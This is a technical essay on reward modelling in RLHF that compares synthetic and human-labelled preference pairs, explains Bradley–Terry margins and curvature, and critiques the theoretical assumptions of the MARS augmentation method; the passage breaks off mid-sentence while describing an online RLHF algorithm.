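# Whether synthetic hard preference pairs are harder than human-labelled pairs in reward modelling

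## Preference pairs, margins and two meanings of "hard"

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the answer. Developers use reward models because pretraining, which teaches a language model to predict text, does not by itself make its answers helpful, accurate or safe. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can read two answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

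A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that raters are asked for comparisons instead of scores because they may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Errors in the reward model's scores matter a good deal because the language model's training searches for responses that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without it, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

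Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also make pairs by machine. A model may write new answers, pick the better of two existing ones, or paraphrase the answers of an existing pair (the seed pair). In a synthetic pair, the responses, the label or both come from a model and are made to add training data. In a human-labelled pair, a person picked the preferred response, whether people or models wrote the responses. The theory behind *MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026), a method for adding synthetic pairs during reward-model training, rests on the intuition that synthetic pairs are harder than human-labelled ones. Whether they are depends on which of two meanings of "hard" is used, because a pair that is hard in one sense is often not hard in the other.

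### From choices to scores

Nearly all reward modelling on pairs uses the Bradley–Terry model, a general method for ranking things from head-to-head comparisons. *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and, independently, to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The model supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that people's choices between two responses depend only on the difference between their rewards:

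P(chosen preferred) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The difference Δ is the margin. To train a reward model, developers replace r with the network's scores and minimise the average of −log σ(Δ) over all the pairs. For each pair, they compute the loss from the two responses' scores and adjust the network's weights to widen the margin in favour of the chosen response.

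| Margin Δ | Probability that the chosen response wins | Loss −log σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Negative margins mirror these values. A margin of −1 gives a probability of 27%, and a margin of −3 gives 5%, with a loss of about 3.05. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ), so pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change the weights, and pairs that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin change them most.

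The formula does not allow for ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the model, which forces a strict preference even between two equally good answers. When an annotator has to choose between such answers, the resulting label looks exactly like one from a pair on which everybody agrees. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference.

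Preference strength can still affect the fitted scores, either through repeated labels on the same pair or through what the network learns from other pairs. If 62 of 100 annotators pick the same response, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a margin of about 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%. If the pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so it is left to the other pairs and any limits the developer places on the network to keep the margin from growing. Labels on related pairs affect this margin because a network tends to give similar answers similar scores. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that standard RLHF collects no explicit signal of strength and relies entirely on this generalisation between comparisons to learn it.

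### Three margins

The word "margin" covers three quantities, and an argument about one of them does not carry over to the others for free.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's choices depend on the difference in true reward between two responses, called the latent margin. It can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from enough votes. If 73% of a large group pick the chosen response, the latent margin is about 1. With four annotators, the estimate is very rough. A three-to-one split corresponds to a margin of 1.1, but four people could easily split that way when the true margin is 0 or 2. A unanimous vote gives no finite estimate.

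Stated preference strength is an annotator's own grade of how much better the chosen response is. Some datasets include this grade, and in others it can be derived from ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares the helpfulness ratings one person gave to two responses, and counts a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that such grades take extra annotation effort and that people have trouble judging the strength of their own preferences. They also consider indirect signs, such as response time. A quick choice often indicates a strong preference, but some annotators are quick at everything, so it works best to compare response times among choices by the same person.

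The model margin is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, at a given point in training. Anyone with the model can calculate it exactly with little compute, which explains why methods that look for hard pairs tend to use it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recompute it at every epoch (a full pass through the training data), so a pair that counts as hard in one epoch may be easy in the next, although its text is the same.

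A model's margin can also differ from careful human judgement in ways that more training on the same labels will not fix. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who pay only partial attention to a comparison and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a default, so the fitted reward includes it. The scores then misrank a pair whenever the default favours the worse response more strongly than the quality difference annotators attend to favours the better one.

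### Why scores have no fixed unit

A raw reward score of 4.2 means nothing on its own, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the differences between scores nor the predicted choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states this standard result for the model in general, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) conclude from it in *HelpSteer2* that Bradley–Terry rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that getting a probability from a single score requires first fitting a separate calibration step.

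Margins avoid this problem because subtraction removes the added amount, but they still change with the scale of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) writes the model with an explicit choice temperature, a number for how erratic people's choices are, and notes that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Reward modelling normally fixes the scale by setting the temperature to 1. Under that convention, the latent margin measures the difference in quality relative to how inconsistent the people choosing are, so the same two answers have a smaller latent margin among careless raters than among careful ones.

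A reward model that has trained for longer, or under weaker restraints, can have much larger margins than another without ranking anything better. Doubling every score doubles every margin but does not change pairwise accuracy (the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher). Some reward models do not use the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to predict human ratings between 0 and 4 by minimising squared error, so a gap of 1 in its helpfulness score is one step on a rating scale and does not imply a 73% preference probability, as it would under Bradley–Terry.

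Suppose one group reports an average margin of 0.8 on human-labelled pairs, and another group, using a different reward model, reports 0.5 on synthetic pairs. These figures don't establish which pairs are harder, because the two models may score on different scales. To compare the sets, researchers need to score both with the same model at the same point in training, or use a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as pairwise accuracy. Even with a single model, the comparison can be misleading if the model was trained on one of the sets, because training widens the margins on the pairs it uses.

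### Two ways for a pair to be hard

Take an invented prompt, "Why does the Moon have phases?", with three invented pairs of answers.

In the lamp pair, both answers are correct and equally good. One describes the sunlit half of the Moon, and the other suggests walking around a ball lit by a lamp. Readers are evenly split between them. However, the reward model has learned to score bulleted lists higher. The lamp answer happens to be a list, and the pair's only annotator happened to choose it, so the model margin is well above zero.

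In the shadow pair, the rejected answer is three polished paragraphs that give the correct cycle length and phase names but wrongly attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow. The chosen answer explains the phases correctly in two plain sentences. A careful reader can easily pick the better answer, but the reward model scores the polished one higher.

Both answers in the eclipse pair are again correct, but one is brief and the other is longer because it digresses into eclipses. Only some readers like the digression, and the reward model gives the two answers almost the same score.

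| Pair | Careful readers who pick the chosen answer | Latent margin | Model margin | Close pair? | Model-hard pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 50% | 0 | +2.0 | yes | no |
| Shadow | 95% | 3 | −1.0 | no | yes |
| Eclipse | 52% | 0.1 | +0.1 | yes | yes |

A close pair has a latent margin near zero, so people split on it. A model-hard pair is one that the reward model ranks wrongly or with a margin near zero, whether or not people find it clear. The difference affects how useful a label is. The label on the shadow pair is reliable and corrects a real fault in the model. The label on the eclipse pair is close to random, and training on it pushes the two scores apart in a direction that another annotator might well have reversed.

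The lamp pair shows how hard it can be to separate the two properties in practice. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the model margin would have been −2.0 and the pair would have counted as badly misranked, even though the prompt, answers and model were the same. When readers split evenly, any reward model, however good, will disagree with about half of the labels.

Label noise, meaning labels that differ from what most competent annotators would choose, also produces low margins. If an annotator marks the wrong answer in an easy pair, a good reward model will give that pair a negative margin. A low margin may therefore mean that people disagree, that the model has something to learn, or that the label is wrong, and the margin alone is not enough to determine which. It also matters whether "low" means negative or near zero. If pairs count as harder the closer their margins are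 to zero, the shadow pair (−1.0) looks easier than the eclipse pair (+0.1), even though the model gets the shadow pair wrong and the eclipse pair right.

### The recurring datasets and their labellers

Five datasets supply most of the evidence, and people did not label all of them.

- HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has human labels. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) puts it at about 160,000 samples, with crowdworkers picking the more helpful response in one part and the more harmful one in the other.
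- UltraFeedback has labels from a model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each of 63,967 instructions, and GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Pairs come from comparing those scores.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, is mixed. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, employed 28 annotators in a joint process with AI; people and a model assessed the safety of each answer, and human preferences between answers built on those assessments. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) names GPT-4 as the assisting model.
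- HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has human ratings. Wang and colleagues engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States, at least three for each response, to rate two responses to each of 10,681 prompts.
- MultiPref has human labels on about 10,000 pairs. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each one, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), and they could record a slight preference or a tie.

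*MARS* describes its starting data as human-labelled and tests its method on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, but no person picked the preferred responses in UltraFeedback. Comparing UltraFeedback's original pairs with paraphrases of them therefore compares two kinds of synthetic pair and provides little evidence about human labels. Models also wrote most of the responses in HelpSteer2, but a pair with model-written responses is not synthetic if a person chose between them.

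Some experiments on such data use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

A claim that synthetic pairs have smaller margins could be about latent margins or model margins. If it is about latent margins, the evidence has to be people's votes and grades on both kinds of pair. Evidence about model margins consists of scores from a named reward model, reported with its stage of training and whether it had already seen the pairs. *MARS* states its assumption in terms of model margins and justifies it on the grounds that human preferences are clearer. We therefore need to establish which kind of margin, if either, is smaller in synthetic data, and how it was measured.

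## The argument that close pairs teach more, and the assumption it rests on

*MARS* bases its argument for hard pairs on curvature, which is how sharply the training loss bends as the reward model's weights change. If the loss is flat around its lowest point, many different weights fit the data about equally well. Sharper curvature narrows that range, because even a small change in the weights makes the fit clearly worse. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that pairs with a model margin near zero (low-margin pairs) supply the most curvature, so synthetic data should concentrate on them.

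### How much each pair bends the loss

The derivation uses a linear reward model. A fixed function φ turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where θ is the list of weights. In a neural network, φ corresponds roughly to everything below the last layer. The margin of a pair z is then

Δ(z) = θᵀψ(z), where ψ(z) = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

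The vector ψ is the difference between the features of the two responses. Training such a model amounts to what Zhao describes as logistic regression on reward differences, so the textbook formulas for logistic regression apply. Differentiating the loss −log σ(Δ) once with respect to the weights gives the gradient, which determines the next training step. Differentiating it twice gives the Hessian, the matrix that describes curvature:

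gradient = −(1 − σ(Δ)) ψ

Hessian = c(Δ) ψψᵀ, where c(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))

The number c(Δ) is the curvature factor. The pair's curvature along a direction v in weight space is c(Δ)(vᵀψ)², so it depends on how close the margin is to zero and how much the two responses differ along v.

| Model margin Δ | Gradient weight 1 − σ(Δ) | Curvature factor c(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
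| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The two weights rank pairs differently. The gradient weight is largest for pairs that the model confidently misranks, while the curvature factor peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The shadow pair from the Moon example, which people find clear but the model misranks at −1, therefore has a larger gradient weight and a smaller curvature factor than the eclipse pair at +0.1.

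Curvature also doesn't depend on whether a label is right. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns ψ into −ψ and Δ into −Δ, which leaves the Hessian the same. Randomly reversing half the labels in a dataset would therefore not change its curvature at the current weights.

The formula still has a sound statistical basis. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, c(Δ) is both the variance of a single vote on a pair with latent margin Δ and the amount of information that vote gives about the margin. When 95% of people would choose the same response, another vote is nearly always as expected and barely changes the estimate. A new vote is most informative when opinion is evenly split, which is a good reason to send close pairs to more annotators. This reasoning applies to new votes, but *MARS* adds paraphrases that keep the label of their seed pair.

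### The two assumptions and the theorem

Bhattacharjee and colleagues write P for the distribution of the original human-labelled pairs and Q for the distribution of the synthetic ones. Training uses a mixture of both:

R = αP + (1 − α)Q

where α is the share of human-labelled pairs. For each distribution they take the average Hessian, I_P, I_Q or I_R, which they call the average curvature. They interpret it as a version of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how much data reveal about unknown parameters. The statement A ⪰ B means that matrix A has at least as much curvature as matrix B in every direction.

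Assumption 1 separates the two kinds of data completely. There are two constants, 0 < γ_aug < γ_org, such that

|Δ| ≥ γ_org for every human-labelled pair, and |Δ| ≤ γ_aug for every synthetic pair.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues rest it on the intuition that human preferences are clearer, and cite no measurement of the two margins.

Assumption 2 concerns variety. For some constant β > 0,

E_Q[ψψᵀ] ⪰ β E_P[ψψᵀ]

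where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two distributions. In every direction, the squared feature differences among synthetic pairs must average at least β times those among human-labelled pairs. Without such a condition, a thousand near-identical synthetic pairs could all have margins near zero and supply curvature in only one direction.

Theorem 1 combines the two:

I_R ⪰ [α + (1 − α)γ_curv] I_P, where γ_curv = β c(γ_aug) / c(γ_org)

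If γ_curv is above 1, adding the synthetic pairs raises the average curvature in every direction. The proof takes four steps.

1. The curvature factor shrinks as |Δ| grows, so no human-labelled pair has a factor above c(γ_org). Hence c(γ_org) E_P[ψψᵀ] ⪰ I_P.
2. For the same reason, no synthetic pair has a factor below c(γ_aug), so I_Q ⪰ c(γ_aug) E_Q[ψψᵀ].
3. Assumption 2 replaces E_Q[ψψᵀ] with β E_P[ψψᵀ] in the second step, and the first step then gives I_Q ⪰ γ_curv I_P.
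4. The average curvature of the mixture is αI_P + (1 − α)I_Q, and putting in the bound on I_Q gives the theorem.

It follows that the smallest eigenvalue of I_R, which is the curvature in its flattest direction, is at least α + (1 − α)γ_curv times that of I_P.

### The size of the guarantee

Suppose that every human-labelled pair has a margin of at least 1, every synthetic pair has a margin of at most 0.2, and there are two synthetic pairs for each human-labelled one. Then γ_org = 1, γ_aug = 0.2 and α = 1/3. The curvature factor is 0.197 for the human-labelled pairs and 0.248 for the synthetic ones, a ratio of 1.26. With β = 1, the guaranteed factor is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1.26) = 1.17, or at least 17% more curvature. With β = 0.5, the guaranteed factor is 0.75, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss. It guarantees a gain only if β is above 1/1.26, or about 0.79.

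In this example, however, β can't be anywhere near 0.79, because the two assumptions restrict each other. The conflict appears when v is the weight vector θ itself. In that direction the feature difference of a pair, θᵀψ, is simply its margin, so Assumption 2 requires the average squared margin of the synthetic pairs to be at least β times that of the human-labelled pairs. Assumption 1 keeps the first average at or below γ_aug² and the second at or above γ_org². Together they give

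β ≤ (γ_aug / γ_org)²

which is 0.04 in the example. The guaranteed factor is then at most 0.37. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't discuss this limit.

The curvature along θ does fall, so a sharper proof would not help. A pair's curvature in that direction is c(Δ)Δ², which is 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.0099 at a margin of 0.2. If every human-labelled pair has a margin of 1 and every synthetic pair has a margin of 0.2, the mixture has 37% of the curvature of the human-labelled data alone. For synthetic margins of 0.2 to raise curvature in every direction, every human-labelled pair would need a margin of more than about 9, which means a predicted preference of 99.99%. If γ_org is below about 2.4, no choice of γ_aug can achieve this.

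Moving the weights along θ scales all the margins by the same factor, and pairs with margins near zero carry almost no information about that factor. This matters little for ranking, which doesn't depend on the scale of the margins. The theorem can be fixed by limiting Assumption 2 and the conclusion to directions at right angles to θ, which means dropping the claim that curvature rises in all directions. The same proof then works without the limit on β, and the figures of 1.17 and 0.75 hold for those directions.

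### Low-margin pairs in the human data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that Assumption 1 is a simplification. They note that human-labelled datasets do contain low-margin pairs, and that *MARS* gives those pairs the most paraphrases. They defend the assumption by arguing that such pairs are outliers in the original data.

That defence doesn't fit the assumption, which applies to every human-labelled pair, so the closest pair in the dataset sets γ_org. If 1,000 margins were spread evenly between 0 and 3, the smallest would be around 0.003, and the ratio of the two curvature factors could not exceed 1.000002. A few outliers would remove the guarantee, even if they barely changed the average curvature.

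The assumption is also hard to reconcile with how *MARS* produces its data, which is by paraphrasing the seed pairs with the lowest margins. If Assumption 1 held, even those seeds would have margins of at least γ_org, and every paraphrased pair would have a smaller margin than any of them. Paraphrasing would therefore have to make pairs reliably harder for the reward model. If it doesn't, synthetic pairs have low margins because their human-labelled seeds do.

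The paper tests its theory only on human-labelled pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF with an existing reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with about 435 million parameters. They sorted the pairs by |Δ| into five bins of 200. For each bin, they calculated the average curvature factor and the smallest eigenvalue of the average Hessian, using only the weights of the model's final classifier. Both were highest in the bin with the smallest margins and fell steadily as the margins grew. A second version of the check in the appendix, labelled as PKU-SafeRLHF, shows the same pattern.

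The average curvature factor c(Δ) would fall across the bins for any model and any data, including random scores, because the pairs are binned by |Δ| and c(Δ) decreases as |Δ| grows.

The eigenvalues could in principle have come out differently, but they are hard to interpret. DeBERTa-v3-large represents a text with 1,024 numbers, and 200 pairs can produce curvature in at most 200 directions. The curvature in the other directions is exactly zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is also zero unless the calculation adds a small constant or leaves some directions out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that the values are small because of the low-rank approximation and that their order across bins is stable. But rounding errors tend to grow with the size of a matrix's entries, so they could produce the same order.

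The check gives some evidence against Assumption 1. The paper presents the lowest bin as hard and ambiguous, and that bin holds a fifth of a human-labelled sample. The bin was defined to hold a fifth, so its size doesn't show how many pairs fall below any particular margin. But if the margins in even this bin were far from zero, it could not illustrate how ambiguous pairs affect the loss.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give another reason to doubt that low margins are exceptional in HH-RLHF. All ten language models they tested on the dataset scored below 0.74 on ROC AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This result alone doesn't refute Assumption 1, because the assumption uses the absolute value of the margin, so a human-labelled pair that the model ranks wrongly by a large margin still counts as well separated. But it weakens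 the intuition that models can easily tell which response people preferred.

### Averages are enough

Most of these difficulties come from imposing a stronger condition than the argument needs. Since I_R is a weighted average of I_P and I_Q, the mixture has at least as much curvature as the human data in every direction exactly when I_Q ⪰ I_P. This only requires the synthetic pairs to have at least as much curvature on average, so the two sets of margins can overlap to any extent.

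If all pairs have the same feature difference along a direction at right angles to θ, the curvature in that direction is proportional to the average curvature factor. The table assumes that all synthetic pairs have a margin of 0.2 and again make up two thirds of the mixture.

| Margins of the human-labelled pairs | Their average curvature factor | Synthetic curvature relative to human | Mixture relative to human alone |
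|---|---|---|---|
| All at 3 | 0.045 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 30% at 0, 70% at 3 | 0.107 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 60% at 0, 40% at 3 | 0.168 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| All at 1 | 0.197 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Only the first and last rows satisfy Assumption 1. In the second row, almost a third of the human-labelled pairs are harder for the model than any of the synthetic ones, but the synthetic pairs have 2.3 times the average curvature factor. This advantage disappears only when about 99% of the human-labelled pairs have a margin of zero. Finding low-margin pairs in human data therefore refutes Assumption 1 as written, but not the idea behind it, which requires synthetic pairs to have a higher average curvature factor than human-labelled ones under the same model. Researchers could measure this directly.

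Assuming equal feature differences favours the argument for close pairs. The Hessian multiplies c(Δ) by ψψᵀ, and a pair may have a low margin simply because its two responses are nearly the same. A pair with a margin of 0.2 and a feature difference of length 0.1 adds about 0.0025 to the total curvature, while a pair with a margin of 3 and a feature difference of length 1 adds 0.045, about 18 times as much. Because c(Δ) can't exceed 0.25, near-duplicate responses contribute almost nothing, however uncertain the model is about them.

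### From curvature to learning

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that higher curvature improves conditioning and makes training more stable. Conditioning normally refers to the condition number, the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix divided by the smallest. When this ratio is large, plain gradient descent trains slowly, because steps small enough for the steepest direction make slow progress in the flattest one.

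The theorem gives a lower bound on the curvature in each direction but no upper bound. Suppose the human data have curvatures of 0.10 and 0.20 in two directions, for a condition number of 2, and the synthetic data have 0.15 and 1.00. The synthetic data have at least 1.5 times as much curvature in both directions. At α = 1/3, the mixture has curvatures of 0.13 and 0.73. Both are higher than in the human data, as the theorem requires, but the condition number has risen from 2 to 5.5, so gradient descent would be slower.

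If all curvatures rose by the same 17%, the condition number would not change. The effect would be the same as multiplying the loss by 1.17, which a developer can do without any new data. In the paper's own experiments, this would have almost no effect on training, because the AdamW optimiser they use divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients, which largely cancels any constant multiplier on the loss.

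A well-behaved loss also doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking. *Mind the Gap*, a theoretical paper on preference learning, proves that driving standard losses to zero can leave a neural network's true ranking error arbitrarily high. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that difficult pairs contain useful information but can destabilise training with preference-based losses such as DPO's. Curvature alone doesn't determine which of these effects will be larger.

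### Why a copied label adds no information

The link between curvature and information depends on each label being a separate observation. Paraphrasing both responses of a human-labelled pair and keeping the label adds no new observation, because nobody has chosen between the new responses. If the original annotator picked the worse response by mistake, every paraphrased pair has the same wrong label.

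Statisticians handle such cases with the sandwich formula. Imagine collecting the same dataset many times with new annotators and fitting the reward model each time. The fitted weights would vary from one round to the next. For large datasets, their variance is approximately

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

where H is the Hessian summed over all training pairs and J is the variance of the summed gradient between rounds. H measures how firmly the loss holds the weights in place, and J measures how much the random element in people's choices pushes them around. If every label is a separate vote and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, J equals H and the variance reduces to H⁻¹. More curvature then does mean more certainty.

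Copying pairs breaks the equality between H and J. If a developer includes every pair three times, H triples. Each vote's contribution to the gradient also triples, and because variance grows with the square of that contribution, J becomes nine times as large. These changes cancel in the formula, so the estimate's variance stays the same. Someone who looked only at H would wrongly conclude that this variance had fallen by two thirds.

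*MARS* concentrates its paraphrases on low-margin pairs. If the paraphrases were exact copies, this would be slightly worse than copying every pair. Suppose the latent margins match those of the human data in the second row of the last table, with 30% at 0 and 70% at 3. The developer wants to estimate a single weight that affects all pairs equally, and could either add two copies of each low-margin pair or ask two more people to judge each of those pairs. All figures are per original pair.

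| Training data | H | J | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 0.107 | 0.107 | 9.4 |
| Plus two copies of each low-margin pair | 0.257 | 0.707 | 10.7 |
| Plus two new votes on each low-margin pair | 0.257 | 0.257 | 3.9 |

Copying existing votes raises the curvature as much as adding new ones. But new votes cut the variance by 58%, while copying increases it by 14% because it gives some votes three times the influence of others without making them more reliable. This increase matters because close pairs have the least predictable labels. Zhao points out that labels may become noisy when the two responses are too similar.

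The formula describes a model trained on plenty of data until its loss is as low as possible, and real reward models often stop well short of that. In a short training run, repeating a pair also gives the model more training steps on it, which can help if the model has not yet learned all it can from the pair. The developer could get the same effect by giving the pair more weight or training for longer.

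Paraphrases could also be more useful than exact copies because their features differ from the original's. Training on a paraphrase with the same label teaches the model that the change in wording should not affect the preference. When that is true, it can stop the model from relying on incidental phrasing. *RRM* (2024) describes an earlier method built on a similar idea. It recombines prompts and responses from different examples and labels the new pairs by a rule based on whether each response was written for the prompt. Both methods add a developer's belief about what should and should not matter to people. The value of that information depends on whether the belief is correct, not on how close the pair is, and a paraphrase of an easy pair might teach the same lesson about wording.

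### Whose margin is small

The theorem uses the reward model's margins at its current weights, but the justification for Assumption 1 is about latent margins. Clear human preferences produce wide model margins only if the reward model has already learned to reproduce those preferences fairly well.

At the start of training, the model has not yet learned to tell clear pairs from close ones. If all the weights are zero, all margins are zero too, so every pair has a curvature factor of 0.25 and no positive γ_org exists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that their starting model ranked pairs at close to chance, so the human-labelled pairs could not have been clear to it, even if they were clear to people.

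Later in training, Assumption 1 could come closer to holding for reasons unrelated to human clarity. Training widens the margins of the human-labelled pairs, but a newly written paraphrase may have a margin closer to zero because its wording is unfamiliar. The gap between the two would then measure how well the model had memorised its training data, and it might disappear after another epoch on the paraphrases.

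The information argument also depends on latent margins. The Hessian at the current weights matches the information in a new vote only when the model's predicted probabilities are about right. The model gives the eclipse pair a margin of 0.1, and readers do split almost evenly on it, so the pair's curvature factor is accurate. Another pair could have the same model margin because the model missed an obvious factual error. Its curvature factor would still be 0.249, even though 95% of readers would agree on the answer and the information in a new vote would be only 0.045. Training on that pair may be very useful because the model is wrong about it, but the gradient reflects this error better than the curvature does.

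Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *MARS: Margin and Semantic-Aware Data Augmentation for Reward Modeling*. In the first abstract, they claimed theoretical guarantees of higher average curvature. In the new one, they mention neither curvature nor guarantees, and rely on experiments instead. They still give priority to low-margin pairs, but add semantic distance as a second criterion, to sharpen the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. This fits the Hessian better than a rule based on margins alone, because responses that differ more tend to have a larger ψ. They may still rely on Assumption 1, since the paper could keep a theorem that its abstract leaves out.

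## Other statistical results on clear and close comparisons

The curvature argument behind *MARS* supports using close pairs, while some older statistical theory supports using clear ones. The conclusions differ because they concern different tasks. Clear pairs are easier to rank, but close pairs are better for measuring how far apart two responses are.

### Noise conditions from classification theory

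Deciding which of two responses most people prefer is a classification problem that gets harder as opinion approaches an even split. In the shadow pair from the Moon example, 95% of readers prefer the same response, so a single vote matches the majority's choice 95% of the time. In the eclipse pair, only 52% do, so identifying the majority's choice with the same reliability takes about 1,700 votes.

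Classification theory has two standard conditions that limit close comparisons. If p is the probability that people choose a given response, Massart's condition requires p to differ from 1/2 by at least some fixed amount on every pair. Tsybakov's weaker condition allows close pairs but requires them to become rarer as p approaches 1/2. Both lead to faster learning. In the textbook case, where the best possible classifier belongs to a fairly simple family, the extra error from having only n labels shrinks roughly as 1/√n in general and as 1/n under Massart's condition. With 10,000 labels, these rates give 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants.

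*MARS* makes an assumption of the same form about human-labelled pairs, but applies it to model margins. If every pair had a latent margin of at least 1, p would be at least 0.23 away from 1/2. This clarity is an advantage in classification theory, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat it as a lack of curvature that synthetic pairs can make up for.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, adapt Tsybakov's condition to reward models. They measure regret, the average true reward lost by picking the response that the model scores highest instead of the one that is really best. For the best response to a prompt and any alternative, they assume that

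share of prompts with P(best preferred) − 1/2 ≤ t is at most C t^(α/(1−α))

where C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A higher α means fewer close calls. At α = 1/2, for example, the share of prompts within t of an even split is at most proportional to t. The condition covers only comparisons that involve the best response, so two mediocre answers can be as close as they like.

Let E be the average squared error of the model's reward estimates, added up over the responses to a prompt. Luo and colleagues show that regret is at most a constant times E^(1/3) without the condition. With it, the exponent rises to 1/(3 − 2α), which tightens the bound when E is small. To prove this, they split the prompts by whether the best response leads by more or less than a threshold η. If it leads by less, a wrong choice adds little regret, and the condition makes such prompts rare. If it leads by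 more, the model picks the wrong response only when its estimates are off by more than η, which is uncommon when E is small.

A shorter argument gives stronger bounds. When the model picks the wrong response, the reward lost can't exceed the sum of its errors on that response and the best one. Regret is therefore at most a constant times E^(1/2) without a margin condition, and adding the condition raises the exponent to 1/(2 − α). This argument also avoids a gap in the original proof, which bounds the loss on close prompts by η. That bound holds for two responses, but with more than two the model could pick one far worse than the runner-up.

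| α | Exponent in the paper | Regret bound at E = 0.01 | Exponent from the shorter argument | Regret bound at E = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 1/3 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.05 |
| close to 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The bounds in the table leave out constants. Clear preferences still help under the shorter argument, but by less than in the paper's comparison.

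Luo and colleagues attribute much of RLHF's success to clear human judgements, but they test this only on simulated choices. In one experiment, they generated 16,384 training pairs from a known reward function and replaced the choice probabilities of between 10% and 80% of them with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on clean test data rose with the share of altered pairs. However, the new probabilities did not depend on the true rewards, so a response that people should prefer 98% of the time could be assigned a probability near 50%. In a genuinely close pair, the two rewards are nearly equal, so learning the wrong order adds little regret. The experiment therefore shows the harm done by label noise rather than by close pairs.

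The condition limits how much regret a given E can cause, but it does not reduce E. Wide margins actually loosen the paper's bound on E, because the bound divides by the smallest curvature factor over the allowed range of reward differences. If differences can reach 6 instead of 3, this factor falls from 0.045 to 0.0025, which alone makes the bound about 18 times larger.

### Why lopsided comparisons reveal little about size

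The same factor is also a problem in online RLHF, where annotators compare new responses that the language model writes during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, assume that all true rewards lie within a range of width R_max. They note that guarantees for earlier online methods require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with R_max.

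The problem comes from converting choice probabilities back into rewards. For small errors,

error in the margin ≈ error in the choice probability / c(Δ)

where c(Δ) is the curvature factor. At a margin of 0, the error in the margin is 4 times the error in the probability. At 3 it is 22 times, at 6 about 400 times, and at 10 about 22,000 times. Preference rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same in a sample of votes, yet they correspond to margins of 4.6 and 6.9.

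Chen and colleagues argue that a poor choice of opponent makes this worse. Some methods compare each new response with one from the starting model. Once the current model is much better, it wins nearly every time, and the votes no longer separate a good response from an excellent one. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, raises the standard in stages:

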